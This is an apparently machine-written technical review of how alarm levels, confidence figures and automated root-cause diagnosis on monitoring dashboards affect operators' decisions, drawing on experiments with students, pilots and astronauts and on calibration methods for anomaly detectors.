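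Based on counts from the earlier experiment, the strict alarm would give no alert for about seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with one for the low-threshold alarm. Students using the strict alarm nevertheless missed significantly fewer faults than any other group. They acted on the alarms so consistently that they all made the same number of errors of each kind. The strict alarm also gave the highest combined sensitivity of student and system. The four-level system was significantly better than the low-threshold binary alarm on this measure, but the three-level system was not.

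The students appear to have simplified the four levels, since ten of the 14 users ignored at least 90% of yellow warnings and half acted on at least 90% of amber ones. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) found that their 48 participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but did no better with five than with four. These experiments suggest that people can distinguish four alert levels but often respond to them in only two or three ways.

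Zirk and colleagues recommend stricter binary alarms where operators cannot check an alert. That advice depends heavily on misses and needless repairs costing the same. With 7 misses and 11 needless repairs, the strict alarm would cost 18 units if each error cost one unit, but 81 if a miss cost ten. In the second case, acting on every alert from the low-threshold alarm would cost 49. A strict threshold is useful mainly when operators would otherwise ignore many alerts, and it guarantees some misses because some faults never trigger an alert.

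Zirk and colleagues accept that few designers would choose an alarm that misses more events, and they suggest four levels as a compromise. This keeps the weak alerts on the screen, but it reduces misses only if operators respond to them. If operators responded as the 2014 students did, the four-level system's total penalty would be about 107 when misses are penalized heavily, which is higher than the strict binary alarm's.

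Extra levels can help more when operators have their own evidence, such as a plot of the suspect channel. A strong alert can then outweigh a plot that looks normal, while a weak one should not. But the possible improvement is small. For an operator and a binary alarm with a d′ of 1 each, Meyer and Kuchar's limit on the combined d′ is about 1.3. It would rise only to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, if the operator could use the detector's exact measurement. Any number of levels would give a result between those two values, provided that the binary threshold is well placed and the operator combines the evidence correctly.

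### Why some experiments found no benefit

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reported two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while a small display showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three nautical miles. To help them, the system gave alerts either by colouring the border of the display or by voice. The graded version added a middle level for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, which were the hardest to judge.

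Three-level alerts had no general benefit in either experiment. In the first, the pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with graded alerts, mainly when the alerts were visual. Graded alerts made responses faster when tracking was easy and slower when it was hard. In the second experiment, which used a lower alert threshold, the pilots responded more slowly and detected conflicts less accurately with visual graded alerts when tracking was hard. This contradicts the 1988 experiment, in which graded alerts improved detection when tracking was hard, according to Wickens and Colcombe. In a dissertation covering four experiments with this kind of display, Colcombe also reported that graded alerts did not offset the harm that a lower threshold did to the pilots' other tasks.

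Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) found clear benefits from grading alarms by likelihood in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*. Sixty students ran a simplified water-heating process while responding to alarms on another screen for two possible faults. Acknowledging an alarm opened the indicators needed to diagnose the fault. The binary alarm was right half the time. In the three-level system, red alarms were right 90% of the time and warnings 10%.

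On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students scored 0.92 at telling real alarms from false ones for the first fault when alarms were graded, and 0.47 when they were binary. The near-chance score is expected, because binary alarms gave the students no way to tell real from false before they opened the indicators. The diagnosis scores are more informative. For the first fault, they were 0.97 with graded alarms and 0.92 with binary ones. For the second, whose indicators could mislead, they were 0.76 and 0.66.

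A newer experiment, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), varied the detector's reliability. Students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Its binary version displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and its graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Each of the 18 students included in the analysis used both versions at one level of reliability.

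The effect of alarm type depended significantly on reliability (p = 0.007). At 70% and 80% reliability, the two versions did not differ significantly. At 90%, the students' d′ was about 2.8 with the binary alarm but only 1.87 with the graded one, below the 2.56 that the detector achieved alone. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable detectors and binary alarms suit more reliable ones. The results support only the advice about more reliable detectors, since graded alarms had no significant advantage at any reliability level.

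The drop at 90% is also hard to explain by the ambiguous messages alone. Only about 16 of every 100 images received "Warning" or "Possible safe". A student who guessed on all 16 and followed the confident messages on the rest would still have reached a d′ of about 2.4. The students must therefore have either done much worse than guessing on the ambiguous images or overruled many correct "Danger" and "Safe" messages. The group had six students, so one or two who misunderstood the system could also have had a large effect.

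A comparison of the PPVs helps to explain why the experiments disagree:

| Experiment | PPV of binary alarm | PPV of highest level | Effect of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and colleagues, 2014 | 43% | 88% | Fewer needless actions |
| Ragsdale and colleagues | 50% | 90% | Better recognition and diagnosis |
| Zhou, 70% reliability | 50% | 69% | No significant difference |
| Zhou, 80% reliability | 63% | 77% | No significant difference |
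| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | No general benefit, some costs |
| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | No general benefit, some costs |
| Zhou, 90% reliability | 79% | 89% | Lower accuracy |

Grading helped where most people had reason to doubt the binary alarm and the highest level was far more trustworthy than that alarm. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the top level was hardly more reliable than the binary alarm, so the pilots had an extra signal to interpret but little new information. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots could judge the aircraft for themselves and Zhou's students could judge the images, but the students in the 2014 experiment had only the signal.

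The threshold results fit the same explanation. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots detected conflicts much better with the lower threshold, while Zirk and colleagues' students did better with the stricter one. In both cases, the better binary alarm was right about 70% of the time. A stricter threshold can restore operators' attention if most alarms are false, but if most are already real, a lower threshold may reduce misses without causing widespread neglect of the alarms. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the pilots' improvement, and they warn against applying it to systems with much lower PPVs.

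### Matching levels to actions

Most operators can do more than act or ignore. They can also check, for example by opening the plots behind an alert. If a check costs k and always reveals the truth in time, it is the cheapest choice when

k/m < PPV < 1 − k/c

An alert isn't worth checking if its likelihood of being real is below the lower limit. Above the upper limit, alerts are so likely to be real that checking them wastes more time than occasionally acting on a false one.

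Suppose that stopping a rover needlessly loses 60 minutes of work, a missed fault loses 300 minutes, and a check takes 10 minutes. Checking is then the best choice when the probability of a fault is between 3.3% (10/300) and 83% (1 − 10/60). Given the PPVs from the 2014 experiment, the operator should stop the rover after a red alarm, check after an amber or yellow warning, and leave it running after a green signal, which is wrong 3.1% of the time. Three levels are enough here because there are only three actions, and amber and yellow call for the same one.

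In the earlier experiment that Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, some participants could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Those with a binary alarm checked 92% of alarms and acted on 1% without checking. Those with a three-level alarm checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and acted on the other 63% without checking. Both groups made equally few errors, but the group with graded alarms completed more of the arithmetic. Grading may therefore save time rather than prevent mistakes when people can check.

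The benefit depends on how burdensome a check is. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no advantage of graded over binary alarms after they made checks more burdensome (*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*). One possible reason is that, under the rule, a higher k narrows the range in which checking is worthwhile. In the rover example, the range disappears when a check takes 50 minutes, so the only remaining options are to act on the alert or ignore it.

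Skipping a check can also make later problems harder to diagnose. In the nuclear simulation by Ragsdale and colleagues, students tended not to respond to warnings about the first fault, so they did not see its indicators. They then had more trouble judging alarms for the second fault, whose indicators could be misleading if the first fault had occurred. Operators who ignore a warning lose this information even when the warning is false.

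A dashboard can help by stating the intended action with each alert level, such as "stop now" or "check within ten minutes". If even the weakest alert is worth a check, calling it a mere possibility may encourage operators to ignore it. Designers need to recalculate the levels when the base rate or the consequences of a wrong decision change. A yellow warning that needs no response while a rover is parked may justify an immediate check when the rover is driving down a slope.

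## Confidence shown as a number

A percentage can distinguish alerts more finely than a set of alarm levels. It is also easier to misread, because "80%" can mean several different things.

### Four meanings of one percentage

Suppose a rover's dashboard shows "Coolant leak: 80%". Depending on the software, the figure could have any of these meanings:

| Meaning | What 80% would tell the operator |
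|---|---|
| Chance that the anomaly is real | About 80 of 100 alerts with this figure have a real anomaly behind them |
| Chance that the named cause is right | About 80 of 100 such anomalies turn out to be leaks |
| Chance that the agent will succeed | The rover finishes its drive in about 80 of 100 similar situations |
| Rescaled score | The score lies 80% of the way up its scale |

Each misreading leads to a different mistake. Suppose the 80% is the chance that the anomaly is real, and the software identifies the right cause for 60% of real anomalies. The chance of a leak is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so an operator who reads the 80% as the chance of a leak will look for one that is probably not there. If the 80% is instead the rover's chance of finishing its drive, an operator who reads it as the chance of a fault will stop a rover that would probably have finished.

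Dividing a severity score of 8 by the scale's maximum of 10 gives "80%", even if only one in twenty alerts with that score is real. *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (2024) points out that squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 is not enough to make them good probabilities. A label such as "Chance that this anomaly is real: 80%" prevents confusion between the first three meanings. A rescaled score should not carry a percent sign, and "severity 8 out of 10" would be clearer.

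### Checking stated confidence against outcomes

A detector has good calibration if its alerts marked 80% are real 80% of the time. Suppose engineers have investigated 1,000 past alerts and grouped them by the confidence shown:

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Real | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 40% | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| 60% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 80% | 100 | 65 | 65% |

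The detector in the table is overconfident at every level. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025), a study of a robotic ankle support, uses two common measures of this kind of error. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, which is 13 percentage points for this detector. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a real anomaly and 0 for a false alarm. A perfect score is 0, and always stating 50% scores 0.25. This detector scores 0.18.

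Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. A detector that marked all 1,000 alerts 27% would have zero calibration error, but the operator could not tell which alerts to check first. Its Brier score would be 0.20, worse than the overconfident detector's. Replacing the overconfident detector's four stated figures with the observed frequencies would remove its calibration error and improve its Brier score to 0.16.

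### Turning scores into probabilities

Platt scaling, one of the standard methods, fits an S-shaped curve to past alerts:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Here s is the score and P is the probability that the anomaly is real. Engineers collect past alerts with known outcomes, choose the values of a and b that best fit those outcomes, and test the curve on alerts they did not use for fitting. With a = −3 and b = 1.2, a score of 2 gives 35% and a score of 4 gives 86%.

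The percentages are reliable only if the curve has the right shape and future alerts resemble past ones. A fair test therefore needs data from a different source. In the ankle study, the researchers left out one wearer at a time, tuned the steepness of their curve on the others, and tested it on the wearer left out. Spacecraft engineers could leave out a whole mission in the same way.

### Conformal p-values

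Platt scaling needs past anomalies, which a new machine doesn't have. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a method that needs only normal readings. The engineers train a detector on some of these readings, score n others, and compare each new score with those n:

p = (number of the n scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 normal scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The method guarantees that a normal reading has at most a 0.5% chance of receiving a p-value of 0.005 or less, whichever detector produced the scores, but a poor detector misses more anomalies. With 999 normal scores, p can never be below 0.001.

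A dashboard that displayed p = 0.005 as "99.5% confidence" would mislead its operator, because a p-value doesn't account for the base rate of anomalies. If one case in a thousand were anomalous and a threshold of p = 0.005 caught 90% of anomalies, only about 15% of alerts would be real.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the readings carries no information. Telemetry often violates this. If most of the normal readings come from the sunlit part of an orbit, ordinary readings during an eclipse may look very unusual. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) give more weight to past errors from conditions like the present ones. This limits how far the false alarm rate can exceed its target, but the limit depends on how much the weighted past still differs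 from the present, which operators usually don't know. The weighting also raises the smallest possible p-value. If 1,999 past errors have an average weight of 0.1, they count as only about 200, and the smallest p-value rises from 0.0005 to about 0.005.

To limit the share of alerts that are false, Hennhöfer and colleagues pass the p-values to the false discovery rate procedure described earlier. In a demonstration on the public Statlog Shuttle dataset, they set the limit at 20%. Of the readings flagged, 18% were false alarms, and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. The three kinds of figure therefore support different statements:

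| Figure | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from Platt scaling | The share of alerts with this figure that are real | A curve that fits, and future alerts like past ones |
| Conformal p-value | How often normal readings look at least this unusual | Exchangeable normal readings |
| False discovery rate | The average share of false alarms among the flagged readings | Valid p-values that depend on each other only in certain ways |

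### When anomalies become rarer

The most serious error is to calibrate a detector where anomalies are common and then use it where they are rare. Suppose 10% of the calibration cases were anomalies, and the detector correctly gives an 80% probability of an anomaly for a certain pattern of readings. If only 1% of cases on the working machine are anomalies, the probability for the same pattern is about 27%.

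The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of an anomaly divided by the probability of normal operation. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this form of the correction for medical tests:

1. Convert the stated probability to odds: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
2. Divide by the odds of an anomaly in the calibration data, 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9. The result, 36, is the strength of the evidence: the pattern is 36 times as common in anomalies as in normal operation.
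3. Multiply by the odds on the working machine, 0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99. The new odds are 36/99, or about 0.36.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.36 / 1.36 = 27%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Let the pattern appear in 36% of anomalies and 1% of normal cases:

| Among 10,000 cases | Anomalies with the pattern | Normal cases with the pattern | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% anomalies | 360 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 80% |
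| 1% anomalies | 36 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 27% |

At a base rate of one in a thousand, the figure would fall to about 3%. Whether the error changes the operator's decision depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless action. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off from the previous section is 9%, so the operator should act at 27% but not at 3%.

Engineers often create this problem by training on data with extra anomalies. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) identifies this as a frequent cause of changed base rates. If half the training cases are anomalies, a stated 80% corresponds to only 4% on a machine with a base rate of 1%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared ways of balancing training data on five datasets. Randomly discarding normal cases did the most harm to the stated probabilities, and the harm grew steeply as anomalies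 became rarer. With 70 normal cases per anomaly, the harm came mainly from having so little data left. Adding artificial examples of anomalies did much less harm.

Correcting for a new base rate works only if engineers know the base rate in the original data and if anomalies and normal operation look the same as they did there. A new flight mode that changes the normal readings breaks the second condition. Software can try to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled cases, but *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that a standard method for this is unreliable if the original probabilities were poorly calibrated. The correction also does not fix errors in the strength of the evidence. If the true strength is 18 instead of 36, the right figures are 67% before the change and 15% after it.

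### Why rare anomalies are hard to check

Testing whether alerts marked 80% are real 80% of the time takes many alerts. If 8 of the first 10 are real, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 49% to 94%. With 100 alerts, the margin would still be about 8 percentage points either way. If the 80% figure is right, about 80 of those 100 alerts would be real. The International Space Station has averaged 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, so collecting 80 there would take about 47 years, even if every one received the same confidence figure.

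When one kind of case is rare, the stated probabilities can be less accurate as well as harder to check. In simulations with 1,000 training cases and 500 measurements per case, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that a standard type of classifier inflated its probabilities more as one class became rarer.

Engineers can get more test cases for a detector by simulating faults, but they choose the base rate in those tests. If the simulated faults resemble real ones, engineers can still use the tests to estimate the strength of the detector's evidence. The dashboard can then combine that estimate with the best available base rate and display the result with its assumption, such as "27%, assuming 1 case in 100 is an anomaly".

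### Experiments with pilots and vehicle operators

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter reported an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a decision aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change from case to case. The display showed the current level and its recent history, according to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association. The pilots who saw this display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working. Their performance improved along with their estimates of the aid's accuracy.

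*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a drawback in the same experiment. Many of the pilots said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which meant rejecting it even when it was right.

Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from displayed confidence in their own experiment. They asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled its confidence in each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned in training that the labels meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time, which exactly matched its actual accuracy.

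The confidence information mainly changed how readily the students agreed with the aid. When confidence was high, they accepted more of the correct advice (91% compared with 87%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64% compared with 74%). Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with confidence information and 1.99 without it, but showing how the aid had calculated its recommendation raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15.

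A percentage did no better in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025). In this experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from an aid. Those who saw a confidence figure followed 75% of its recommended turns, compared with 72% for the others. Neither this difference nor the differences in safety and trust were significant. However, the displayed figures were a poor guide to the aid's accuracy:

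| Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|
| 65–69% | 59% |
| 70–74% | 73% |
| 75–80% | 100% |

The displayed confidence figures varied by only 15 points while the aid's accuracy varied by 41 points, so students had little reason to treat a 66% recommendation differently from a 76% one. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what well-calibrated percentages could do.

### When trust improves but accuracy doesn't

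In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online participants to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI model. Some participants saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people.

Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it trusted the model about equally at every level. Seeing the confidence helped participants match their trust to the model's reliability, but it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their final answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for both the model and the participants. When low confidence led participants to rely on themselves,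 their answers were no better.

In a second experiment, nine participants saw how much each attribute had contributed to the model's prediction. This explanation did not improve accuracy or the match between trust and reliability, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another task. Participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw an AI's answer. Adding explanations increased their confidence but left their accuracy at 48.8%.

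An AI's confidence can also be well calibrated overall but poorly suited to the person using it. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), 703 people played a card game. In each round they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied which cards the players saw.

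In one group, the visible cards tended to point the wrong way whenever the true chance of red differed from the AI's figure. When these players started with the worse guess, they ended with the better one at least 15 percentage points less often than players in the other two groups. Adjusting the AI's figures for the players' own confidence recovered only about 2 points.

Dashboard engineers should check calibration separately for alerts that operators find convincing and alerts that they doubt. For example, if an operator can see a maintenance note that the detector doesn't use, the operator needs to know how often alerts marked 60% are real when such a note exists.

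### Can people correct a misleading figure?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people who identified cities from photographs. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence differed between groups:

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
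| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Good calibration did improve joint accuracy here. Only about a quarter of the participants in the other two groups noticed that the confidence figures were wrong. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters of those with misleading figures then recognised the problem, but their results did not improve overall. They also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its correct advice.

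People can learn to reinterpret a misleading confidence figure if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a neutral AI. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

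The two studies are compatible. Li and Steyvers' participants had no other evidence to weigh and could succeed only by learning what the figure meant. Operators who rarely see a real anomaly get far less feedback, so they probably can't learn from experience to correct for a detector's overconfidence, and engineers have to correct it before the dashboard shows the figure.

### Comparing formats

No experiment above compared all the common formats on the same task, so the results can't establish a best one:

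| Format | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80%" | No significant effect in the ship experiment |
| Frequency | "Correct 8 times out of 10" | Better-matched trust, but no more accurate answers |
| Verbal label | "Highly confident" | More agreement, but no better sensitivity |
| Graph over time | A line showing recent confidence | Fewer stalls among pilots |
| Bar | A bar filled to 80% | Not tested separately |
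| Band on the plot | A shaded range of expected readings | Not tested with operators |

Bartlett and McCarley came closest to a direct comparison. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people in that study judged whether orange or blue dots were more common, using an aid that gave a numerical rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39:1. None of these formats improved their use of the aid.

The choice of format can prevent misunderstandings. Words are easy to read, but operators may disagree about what "highly confident" means, so a verbal label needs a published numerical range. A frequency such as "32 of 40 past alerts like this were real" identifies the cases it refers to and shows how much evidence supports the figure, which "80%" alone does not. A bar needs a label and a scale, or operators may mistake it for a measure of severity.

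A shaded band shows the range expected of normal readings, not the probability of a fault. A 99% band should contain 99% of normal readings, so on a channel with one reading a minute, about 14 normal readings a day will fall outside it. People tend to misread such intervals, even after training. Placing the band on the telemetry plot still lets the operator see whether a reading is far outside the expected range and how long it stays there.

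### When there is no basis for a number

A new spacecraft may have no investigated alerts, and an older one may enter a mode missing from the calibration data. In either case, the dashboard should show "Confidence unavailable: no comparable past alerts" beside the severity score and its threshold. It should not show 50%, because that would mean half of such alerts are real.

If the engineers have enough normal readings from the current mode, the dashboard can show a conformal result in words, such as "about 1 in 200 normal readings looks this unusual". If they know the strength of the evidence but not the base rate, it can show a range of probabilities. In the earlier example, base rates between 0.1% and 1% give a range of 3% to 27%, which may be enough for a decision.

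Some designers show confidence only at certain moments. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* explains that continually monitoring confidence can increase people's workload, and it describes systems that display it only when someone seems to trust a machine too much or too little. Such a dashboard needs to display a hidden figure differently from one it can't calculate, because operators may otherwise take a blank space to mean that the detector is working normally.

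## Finding the cause of a fault

One fault can set off many alerts, and the first may be for an effect several steps removed from the fault. To test a suspected cause, the operator has to work out which other readings it would change and check whether they have changed.

### From symptoms to a cause

Westenhaver (2012), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of the Space Shuttle Cockpit Avionics Upgrade*, describes how a Shuttle crew would have traced the failure of one electrical power controller, which fed sensors, heaters and valves in several systems. When it failed, the engines and hydraulic power units kept running normally, but some of their sensors lost power. The cockpit showed three messages: a pressure problem in the propellant tank, an abnormal temperature in one hydraulic power unit and a low turbine speed in another. Read literally, they meant that the engines might soon stop for lack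 of fuel and that two of the three power units were failing.

To discover this, a crew member had to:

1. look up other readings, on other displays, that showed the engines and power units still running;
2. conclude that the sensors had failed, not the machinery;
3. work out what the failed sensors had in common, from memory of the Shuttle's wiring.

NASA designed new displays that would have shortened the search. The messages would have been much the same, but a summary screen would have marked a fault in the electrical system in red, and a diagram of that system would have shown the failed controller as a red box. A diagram is one of four aids that a display can offer:

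| Aid | What it would show in this case | Work it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Schematic view | The controller in red on a diagram of the electrical system | Remembering which parts feed which |
| Named root cause | "Power controller failed" | Comparing messages and readings |
| Listed effects | The sensors, heaters and valves without power | Working out what else has stopped |
| Linked procedure | The checklist for that controller | Searching for the right instructions |

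Without such aids, one fault could take up most of a crew's attention. *Collaboration on Upgrades to the Space Shuttle Cockpit* (McCandless, 2004) gives the example of a stalled electric motor. The pilot needed 30 to 45 seconds to recognise the pattern of symptoms. The work kept the pilot busy for about four minutes and required five displays, but only one was available.

### The Space Shuttle cockpit trial

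NASA's new displays grouped information by task, while the old ones grouped it by the computer or instrument that supplied it. Westenhaver found that ascent and entry tasks needed at least ten of the old formats but only four of the new ones. The new formats also replaced many columns of green figures with simple diagrams and used one colour scheme throughout.

Between October and December 2003, six crews of three astronauts flew 24 scripted runs in NASA's Shuttle simulator with the old displays. Each run lasted about ten minutes and contained several malfunctions. The crews repeated the runs 8 to 11 months later with the new displays, after about 35 hours of training on them.

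Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues (2009) summarise the results in *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft*. In the hardest scenarios, where several unrelated malfunctions came close together, crews failed to recognise 30% of the malfunctions with the old displays and 10% with the new ones. The slowest quarter of diagnoses took almost two minutes on average with the old displays and 76 seconds with the new ones.

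Every crew used the new displays second, which weakens the comparison. The astronauts may have remembered some of the scripts or become better at handling malfunctions in the meantime. But they had trained on the old displays for years, which would have favoured those. Nobody can separate these influences from the effect of the displays.

The evidence for the 44-second gain is also weaker if the researchers picked the slowest quarter using times from the old displays. A malfunction that once took a crew unusually long would probably take less time on a second attempt, whatever the display. This objection applies less to the fall from 30% to 10%, because the researchers had made those scenarios difficult on purpose.

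Another experiment makes it less likely that the benefit depended on the astronauts' past experience. In *Fault management during dynamic spacecraft flight* (2005), airline pilots with modest training handled simulated Shuttle faults. They missed fewer necessary actions and took fewer wrong ones with the redesigned displays than with the old ones. Errors increased from the early to the late stages of handling a fault, more steeply with the old displays.

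The astronauts in the main trial also rated their workload on the ten-point Bedford scale, where 7 means very little spare capacity. Their mean rating fell from 7.0 to 3.7 in ascent and from 6.1 to 3.5 in entry. Westenhaver attributes the larger fall in ascent to a new map of the runways still within reach. But the ratings for the two phases ended almost level, so the fall in ascent may have been larger because workload started higher. The astronauts' rated awareness of critical systems, such as electrical power and propulsion, also improved more in ascent, although the map did not show them.

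The redesign changed colours, grouping and diagrams at the same time, so the trial can't show which of them helped crews find causes. Westenhaver recommends asking participants in future trials which features helped most, but their answers would be a weak substitute for testing each feature separately. NASA cancelled the upgrade in 2004 for lack of money, and no crew used it in flight.

### Elsie and Besi

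The Shuttle trial did not include automated diagnosis. NASA engineers had designed software to pick out the message closest to the root cause, but never installed it, even in a simulator. Hayashi and colleagues tested that idea for Orion, the capsule NASA was then designing, by comparing two interfaces called Elsie and Besi.

Both had electronic checklists that highlighted the next step and skipped steps that no longer applied. With paper checklists, the crew has to do this themselves. In an earlier Shuttle simulation, several participants never reached the last step for handling a helium leak, although their training had stressed it.

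Elsie's alarm system imitated the Shuttle's. A fault changed the colours on a summary screen and produced a string of messages. The pilot decided which message described the root cause, then searched a menu for the checklist with the same title.

Besi's software compared the telemetry with a model of the electrical system. After five to seven seconds, it displayed one message as the root cause and sounded the main alarm. A pilot who agreed could select that message to open the checklist. Besi also showed voltages and currents as bars instead of numbers and let pilots operate switches directly on the electrical diagram.

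Eight qualified instrument pilots took part after about 12 hours of training. Each flew seven simulated launches with each interface, for a total of 56 trials per interface. Half of the pilots started with Elsie. Every trial contained one or two electrical faults. The pilots also had to watch the flight display and touch any reading that changed colour, which happened every 20 seconds on average.

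A trial counted as failed if the pilot did not use all the proper checklists or left the switches in the wrong final positions:

| | Failed with Elsie | Failed with Besi |
|---|---|---|
| One fault | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Two faults | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| All trials | 15 of 56 | 7 of 56 |

The whole advantage came from the trials with two faults, in which the second fault arrived 55 to 90 seconds after the first. By then, a typical pilot with Besi had opened the first checklist well before, while a typical pilot with Elsie was only just reaching it. The overall difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. In two identical scenarios, pilots with Besi failed none of the four trials in one and three of the four in the other.

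The average times show where Besi's advantage arose:

| Stage | Elsie | Besi |
|---|---|---|
| Initial diagnosis | 43 s | 24 s |
| Opening the checklist | 20 s | 0.5 s |
| Further checks from the checklist | 41 s | 38 s |
| Opening the recovery checklist | 14 s | 1.6 s |
| Recovery | 63 s | 67 s |

Automated diagnosis saved about 19 seconds, even though pilots had to wait several seconds for the software. Opening the first checklist automatically saved about 20 more, and the recovery checklist saved another 12. The links between messages and checklists therefore saved about 32 seconds in all, more than the diagnosis did. This total is approximate because the diagnosis times include trials with two faults and failed trials, and the other times do not.

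The links also need far less software. On the Boeing 777, pilots can open a checklist by selecting the message they consider the root cause. Hayashi and colleagues estimate that adding this feature to Elsie would save up to 20 seconds without automated diagnosis. Part of that saving would only undo a delay the electronic menus had created. On the Shuttle, crews kept the checklists for the most critical faults on cards within reach.

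Help with faults also left pilots more attention for flying. While dealing with faults, they missed 30 colour changes on the flight display with Elsie and 3 with Besi. They had more changes to miss with Elsie because they spent longer on each fault, but only about 1.4 times as long, going by the times above. Eye tracking also supports a shift of attention. In trials with one fault, pilots looked at the flight display 14.6 times a minute with Elsie and 17.1 times with Besi, and the average length of a look did not differ significantly.

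### When the named cause is wrong

A named root cause can do harm if operators accept it without checking. Hayashi and colleagues tested this by making the software give a false cause in two of the 14 scenarios. In both, a sensor wrongly showed a switch out of position, and Besi diagnosed a switch fault that did not exist. Pilots using Elsie had the same faulty sensor but received no diagnosis.

Pilots failed one of the eight trials in which Besi gave a false diagnosis and six of the other 48 Besi trials, a rate of 12.5% in both cases. With Elsie, they failed four of the eight trials that had a faulty sensor. These results show no sign that the false diagnoses misled the pilots.

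Eight trials are too few to rule it out, however. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with false diagnoses would run from 0.3% to 53%. A gap as large as the one between Besi's one failure and Elsie's four would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 12.5% to 25% would take about 150 trials in each condition.

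Besi's checklists may have protected the pilots because they often began with a step to confirm the diagnosis, such as checking that the voltage at a load was low. When only the sensor had failed, the load would still have had power, so this step could expose the mistake. A false diagnosis that fits the readings on the screen would be harder to catch. The software was also wrong in one Besi trial in seven, often enough for pilots to learn to be careful. Operators whose software has been right for a year might check less.

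The time saved by correct diagnoses can be set against the time lost to false ones. If a share q of diagnoses is wrong, each correct one saves 19 seconds and each wrong one costs L seconds, the software saves time on average when

L < 19 × (1 − q) / q

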